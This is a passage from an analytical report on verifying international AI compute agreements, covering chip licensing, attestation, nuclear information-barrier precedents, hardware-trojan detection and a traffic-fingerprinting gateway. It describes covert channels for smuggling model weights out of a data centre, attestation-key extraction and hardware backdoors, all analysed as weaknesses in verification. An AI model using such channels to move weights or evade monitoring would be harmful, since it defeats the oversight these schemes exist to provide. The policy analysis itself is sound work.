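Much of this machinery exists because whoever renews a chip's operating licence can disable the chip by letting the licence lapse. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, suggested that the manufacturer or a regulator renew the licence periodically. If both are American, few Chinese data-centre owners would want such a chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this objection political rather than technical, because many states will not accept a single point of leverage over their computing. He notes that the IAEA cannot remotely disable a nuclear facility.

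Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared nevertheless include offline licensing, a kill-switch or both. American legislators have been more cautious. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a draft of the US Chip Security Act prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and put off performance limits until after a feasibility study. CSIS warned that poorly calibrated rules could erode trust in American chips.

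Supporters of licensing have several replies. Joint approval prevents any single rival from imposing new restrictions, although a rival with a veto might still withhold a renewal. Licences that last for days, as Petrie proposes, leave time to restore a broken connection, but not to resolve a political dispute. Licences that the Prover issues in the Verifier's sight answer the objection best, because the rival can never switch the chips off, but they allow the Verifier only to detect violations, not to prevent them.

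That may be a good trade. In a simple model by Aarne and Petrie, a state has no reason to defect from an agreement as long as

*V* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1,

where *V* is the value of winning an AI race relative to continued cooperation, *c* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the first state to defect wins it. With *V* at 1.5 and *c* at 0.1, the agreement holds if *p* is below 0.74. Enforcement built into chips could raise *p*, because a state that defeated its own locks would be racing against rivals whose chips were still restricted. Verification alone lets the rivals respond at once. However, it also leaves both sides with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a collapse could start a very fast race. The chosen values matter a great deal, and the model treats losing the race as no better than catastrophe.

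### What present chips can support

Nvidia's H100 already has many of the necessary parts. Ansari describes its secure boot, signed attestation reports, and signing keys that the manufacturer fuses onto the chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, adds that public documentation suggests the H100 has secure storage and protection against reinstalling old firmware. He estimated that existing chips with these features could support offline licensing within a year. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have implemented or announced a version of Confidential Computing, though this is little evidence of how well Huawei's version would resist attack.

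Even when chips have these features, they may not be reliable against a state. Baker and colleagues found the security record of leading chip companies mixed at best. In 2020, for instance, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Some records have improved. Publicly known methods for bypassing secure boot on iPhones now work only on phones with software several years out of date. But AI chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and Nvidia's chips lack the isolated, single-purpose security module that many of the experts interviewed for the study recommended. Security can also reduce performance, which is what customers pay for. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture, so correcting one might require replacing millions of chips.

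According to *Attestable Audit* (2026), recent physical attacks have shown that someone with access to a machine can extract the attestation keys of current platforms and forge their reports. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one such technology, explains that its security model assumes the machine's host will not attempt this. *Attestable Audit* recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company. That could work for a commercial audit or a small cluster for running tests, but not for most of a state's AI chips, which the state will keep in its own buildings.

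Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. It rates attestation built on commercial technology as near-term, but a version that could withstand attacks by a state needs research and development, as do detailed workload attestation and hardware off-switches. Requiring several parties to sign before a training run can begin is speculative, and no prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and four more years to deploy them widely. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, so secret or proprietary projects may be further along.

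Ansari argues that chips for a treaty should be tamper-evident, meaning that tampering leaves a trace, but need not be tamper-proof. He describes three kinds of attacker: commercial firms, which would mostly look for software flaws; well-funded non-state groups, which could physically attack selected chips; and states with specialist laboratories. Even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, and inspectors need only a reasonable chance of finding the damage, as with the IAEA's seals. He considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture more serious, because it would affect a whole production run.

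The argument is persuasive for compute accounting, where a violator must corrupt many chips to hide a large training run. It is weaker for Confidential Computing, because a single compromised machine could be enough to steal a model or a secret set of test questions, and discovering the tampering later would not undo the theft. The argument also assumes that attacks leave marks inspectors can recognise, which may not be true of every method of extracting a key.

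### Which problems have moved since 2024

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists the problems researchers would have to solve before governments could rely on such tools, which provides a baseline for judging progress.

According to the catalogue, nobody knew how secure the protected environments on AI chips were, because independent researchers had hardly tested them. Researchers have since learned more about the security of the wider platforms, and it is discouraging that keys have been extracted. The catalogue also listed the problem of making protective enclosures compatible with the cooling and fast connections that AI chips need. Designs have become more detailed, but Ansari still considers the FlexHEG approach to be at the research stage.

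Another problem was extending attestation from one chip to a whole cluster. In 2024, most Confidential Computing on AI chips did not work across several chips at once. Ansari repeats this limitation but cites an older source, which expected Nvidia to remove it in its next generation. Baker and colleagues propose that chips check one another's credentials, but this is a possible protocol, not a tested product.

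Verifying a chip's location looks more promising. Reuel and colleagues called it an open challenge and suggested timing the chip's replies to trusted servers, which limits how far away it can be because no signal travels faster than light. Ansari rates the software version of this method as near-term and cites an estimate of less than $1 million to set up and run it for several years. Equipment built to fake the replies remains a theoretical concern.

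Reuel and colleagues also asked how to verify the use of computing without trusted hardware inside the chip. Two papers from 2026 address this with methods that don't need the AI chip to sign anything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to gather raw evidence of what declared clusters did. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* uses measurements of the electric current feeding an Nvidia H200. Its data include training runs hidden inside declared inference work.

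## Building a device that both sides can trust, or doing without one

Signed records are only as reliable as the device that signs them. The Verifier fears that the Prover, or a manufacturer it influences, has rigged the device to sign false evidence. The Prover fears that the device will copy its models and data for a rival, or contains a hidden function for shutting down its chips. If either side builds the device alone, that side's worry goes away but the other's gets worse.

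An AI agreement would need a device that passes two checks, which arms-control engineers call authentication and certification. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, defines authentication as the inspector's check that equipment works as specified and that nobody has altered it to change the results. Certification is the host's check that the equipment reveals nothing secret.

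### Measuring warheads without revealing them

The closest nuclear precedent is the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002 on ways for inspectors to check plutonium from nuclear weapons. Shea writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that every measuring method the parties considered could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. The parties therefore chose to surround the instruments with an information barrier, meaning equipment and procedures that reduce a secret measurement to a pass or fail result.

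*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the planned system, which would test whether plutonium was present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and whether the mass exceeded an agreed threshold. Its computers would have no hard drives and would hold secret data only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If anyone opened the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit would cut the power. Inspectors could also run the system in an open mode on unclassified samples and see all the data. The measuring instruments would receive no signal showing which mode was on, which would make it harder to rig them to give false readings only during secret measurements.

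This design protected the host better than it reassured the inspector. The host country would manufacture and certify the equipment, which ruled out the IAEA's normal methods of authentication. Shea, who ran the agency's office for the initiative, called authentication its most challenging task. Secrecy also made faults harder to diagnose. Two American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic data. The initiative ended in 2002, and no state ever implemented it. At a seminar in Vienna in 2014, Shea still listed authentication as an unresolved problem (VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014)).

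Britain and Norway instead worked together from 2007 on a single design for an information barrier, and each country built a prototype. The device showed a green light if a sealed container held the declared radioactive material and a red light if it did not. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) explains that the device used standard commercial parts in removable modules. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one removed. By 2014 the two countries had tested an improved version on real plutonium, but *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still describes it as a research tool that would probably be challenging to use in the field.

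Random selection is the other technique that an AI agreement could borrow. Inspectors pick some devices at random from a larger set and take them to their own laboratory, often destroying them, while the rest go into service. Britain and Norway tried a mild form of this in a 2010 exercise, in which the British hosts supplied all the equipment and the Norwegian inspectors chose seals at random. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative on the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2012) reports that the random choice partly made up for the hosts' control of the equipment. The inspectors still had little confidence in their findings, in part because the hosts had told them so little about the building and the containers.

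Tolk points out two limits of such testing. Inspectors cannot take a device away once it has measured something secret, and performance tests miss a "hidden switch", a feature that makes equipment work correctly during testing but lets an adversary alter the results later. Both limits apply to AI chips. A Prover is unlikely to let a rival take away a chip that has held a secret model, so destructive tests are better suited to new chips. AI chips are also far more complex than the nuclear devices, which could be slow, run very little software and report their result with a light. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and must run at full speed.

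### Three routes to a shared design

Under the FlexHEG proposal, both sides would have to trust only the security processor and its enclosure rather than the whole AI chip. Aarne and Petrie compare three ways of designing them.

The quickest option is to vet an existing design. Commercial security modules are already on sale, but their makers hurry products to market, and most customers can't judge how secure they are. Open-source designs such as OpenTitan, a project for a security chip that anyone can inspect, would avoid much of this. But a reviewer might still miss a weakness that the designer planted. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency subtly weakened two American encryption standards. A Chinese reviewer would have that suspicion in mind when reading an American design, even an open-source one.

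States could instead design the parts together from scratch and make each engineer justify every choice to the other side. An engineer who planted a weakness would then need a plausible excuse for it. This route gives the strongest assurance of the three but requires rivals to work closely together for a long time. Britain and Norway, which are allies, had spent eight years on a far simpler device by the time of their 2015 paper. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing" interim standard based on existing technology.

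The third route needs less cooperation. Each bloc would make its own security processor to the same specification, and everything would pass through both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. A backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other had it too, and countries outside both blocs could trust the device if they believed the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the cost of security might rise from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price, which they consider tolerable.

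However, something still has to compare the two outputs, and both sides must trust the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. They don't discuss the risk that either bloc could disable the other's chips by building a processor that deliberately gives a wrong answer on some signal. The arrangement is therefore much better at preventing forgery and spying than at preventing sabotage. It also offers no protection against a mistake in the shared specification, since both processors would implement the mistake.

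In a variation, each bloc would build the enclosures for the other's chips, so it would want them to be hard to break. Aarne and Petrie think this could work for enclosures but not for processors, because the processors' maker could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict its rival.

They expect a mixture of joint design and vetting existing designs to work best. Mathematical proofs can show that software and circuit logic meet a specification, so vetting existing designs may be enough for those parts. They consider joint design most necessary for the physical enclosure, which can't be checked this way.

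### Comparing a finished chip with its design

Even if both sides agree on a chip's design, the factory may not follow it. To check, a laboratory removes the chip's packaging, then polishes or etches away one layer at a time, photographing each with an electron microscope. Analysts reconstruct the transistors and wiring from the images and compare the result with the design files or with a "golden chip", one they know to be good. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes how researchers have begun to automate parts of this work with deep learning.

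The method destroys the chip, and a careful attacker can make the changes hard to see. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) discusses attacks that alter only the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. The wiring looks normal, and analysts have to photograph an additional layer at higher magnification to find the change. A factory could also alter only part of a batch by using a second set of masks, the stencils for printing circuits. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that finding a few unaltered chips would then not show that the rest are unaltered. Laboratories can test more chips without destroying them by comparing their power use or other signals with those of a golden chip, but they first need a golden chip, one known to be unaltered.

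An untrusted designer is a harder problem than an untrusted factory. If only the factory is suspect, the Verifier can compare the chip with a trustworthy design and treat any unexplained difference as evidence of tampering. That comparison cannot reveal a backdoor in the design itself, so if the designer is suspect, reviewers would have to understand what every part of the circuit is for and whether some rare sequence of inputs makes it do something else. Even if they found a flaw, they might not be able to tell whether it was deliberate. An American reviewer of a Huawei chip, or a Chinese reviewer of an Nvidia one, would mainly suspect the designer.

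In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed the countermeasures from design through manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. They also suggest neutral third-party verifiers and ways for companies to share manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets. Their conclusion supports FlexHEG's separation of a small security processor from the AI chip, since the strictest checks are more affordable for a small, slow-changing part.

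### Watching the factory

Aarne and Petrie propose several layers of safeguards for making security processors. Each major bloc would keep a representative at every production site. Manufacturing machines might need an international body's authorisation before producing a different design. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and customers would receive devices at random, so that an attacker who had corrupted a batch couldn't arrange to buy it. Intelligence agencies would earn rewards for finding ways to defeat the whole process.

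Testers would also take a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. They would try to tamper with each one to see whether it disables itself, and compare detailed images of its chip with the design. If a batch contains 1,000 compromised devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

Aarne and Petrie correctly give the chance of catching the batch as 63 per cent, but they mislabel this formula as the probability that testers sample none of the compromised devices, which is about 37 per cent.

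The chance falls to about 10 per cent for 100 compromised devices and to 0.1 per cent for a single device. The sample would offer some protection against a large forbidden training run, which needs many compromised chips, but almost none against the theft of a model, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge may require only one. If testers recognise only half of the bad devices they examine, the 63 per cent chance falls to 39 per cent. It would fall further if the most expensive imaging covered only some of the sampled devices.

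Sampling is only the last layer, however, and an attacker would also have to get past the on-site representatives, the independent tests and the random distribution. Aarne and Petrie conclude that even an imperfect version would probably make the factory a less attractive target than chips already in use. Their conclusion is plausible for new security processors, but the scheme does not help with the millions of AI chips made before anyone monitored the factories.

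### Fingerprinting traffic at the edge of the data centre

Another approach is to monitor the cables instead of trusting the AI chips. Baker and colleagues' layers of verification included network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data passing along a cable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) proposed "digital perimeters" that would keep a fixed record of a cluster's traffic. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explored using outside network equipment to limit bandwidth in order to separate one kind of AI work from another.

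Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues developed the idea into a specific design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their gateway device would sit on every link between an AI data centre and the outside world and handle outgoing traffic as follows.

1. The Prover and the Verifier generate random numbers together. Each side's device commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. Neither side can steer the result.
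2. The gateway uses these numbers to overwrite parts of each data packet's header that the sender could otherwise choose freely. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule. Otherwise the Prover could hide messages in the headers or in the gaps between packets.
3. A processor computes a hash of the packets' contents and sends only the hash to the Verifier.
4. Later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes. For each one, the Prover must send the original data to a separate verification facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same hash.

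Each processor in the gateway belongs to one side, and the other side monitors its output through a passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre so that two parties receive the same signal. The splitter runs no software that anyone could subvert. The Prover can therefore confirm that the Verifier receives only correct hashes, and the Verifier can confirm that the Prover hasn't altered them on the way.

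Hashes can still reveal secrets if each one covers too little data. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its vocabulary may have only about 200,000 of them. If each hash covered one token in a standard message, the Verifier could compute all 200,000 hashes in advance and identify each token in the model's output by its hash. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or computing one hash over many packets.

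The Verifier needs to check only a small share of the records. If 0.1 per cent are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one, however much traffic there is. But in a data centre with 200,000 chips, those false records could hide the work of 200 chips, which would match GPT-3's training run in about six weeks at the rate assumed earlier for an H100. A strict limit on training would require more challenges.

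The Prover would have to keep everything it sent out. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would take 1,260 petabytes of storage a year in the worst case. Hard drives for that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre.

### What could still get out

The largest remaining leak is in the model's output. Because of tiny rounding differences, repeating a computation doesn't always give the same text, so the verification facility has to tolerate small deviations. A Prover could use these deviations to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

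This estimate is for the worst case, in which the data centre runs at full capacity and the Prover controls every output. The leak would shrink if computations were exactly repeatable, and Cankaya and colleagues cite recent software from the Chinese company DeepSeek that achieves this with little loss of speed. A Prover could also fake hardware failures and encode messages in the moment a response breaks off. That would carry only about a kilobit a day, which is far too little to send a model but enough to send a few short answers from a secret one.

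The gateway also examines only what leaves the building, so a forbidden training run whose results stay on site would produce no outgoing record. The Verifier would have to infer that no such run took place by showing that declared work had used up the available computing time. This is the compute accounting described earlier, but without the chips' signatures. Cankaya and colleagues suggest additional taps on the cables between chips, and leave the details to later work. Measurements of electric current, like those researchers have taken on an Nvidia H200, might also reveal chips that are busy when they should be idle.

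The scheme assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway. But the Prover owns the building and could try to send signals by radio, through the power lines or as changes in heat. Cankaya and colleagues leave physical monitoring to others, so their design depends on inspectors, cameras and searches like those used to verify nuclear agreements, and on the Prover continuing to allow them.

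So far the gateway exists only as a design and a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Most of the parts are on the market, and other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The demonstration would test the electronics, but not whether a state could send data out of the building by another route.

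### Chips or cables

The two approaches have nearly opposite strengths.

| | Attestation on the AI chip | Gateway at the data centre's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Can identify the code, data and model directly | Records traffic; the Verifier must rerun work to learn what produced it |
| Existing chips | Only those with suitable security features | Any chip, if the building is sealed off |
| Supply chain | Both sides must trust the design and manufacture of every signing chip | Each side supplies and trusts its own processors |
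| Main weakness | Backdoors and stolen keys | Hidden channels out of the building |

The strongest argument for the gateway is that it reduces the risk from supply chains. The Verifier doesn't have to trust the AI chips, so it need not worry about who designed them. The gateway can also use field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the user sets after buying them. A factory that doesn't know what circuit a chip will hold has difficulty planting a useful backdoor in it.

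The gateway still requires some trust, because the verification facility receives the Prover's original data. The Verifier must believe the facility's results, and the Prover must believe that the data will not leak. Cankaya and colleagues point to one design that relies on attestation. Another option is to rerun the work on ordinary chips and surround them with taps, so that no chip has to be trustworthy. Either way, the facility could be far smaller than the data centres it checks, so the two sides could examine its parts much more thoroughly than they could examine a state's whole stock of AI chips.
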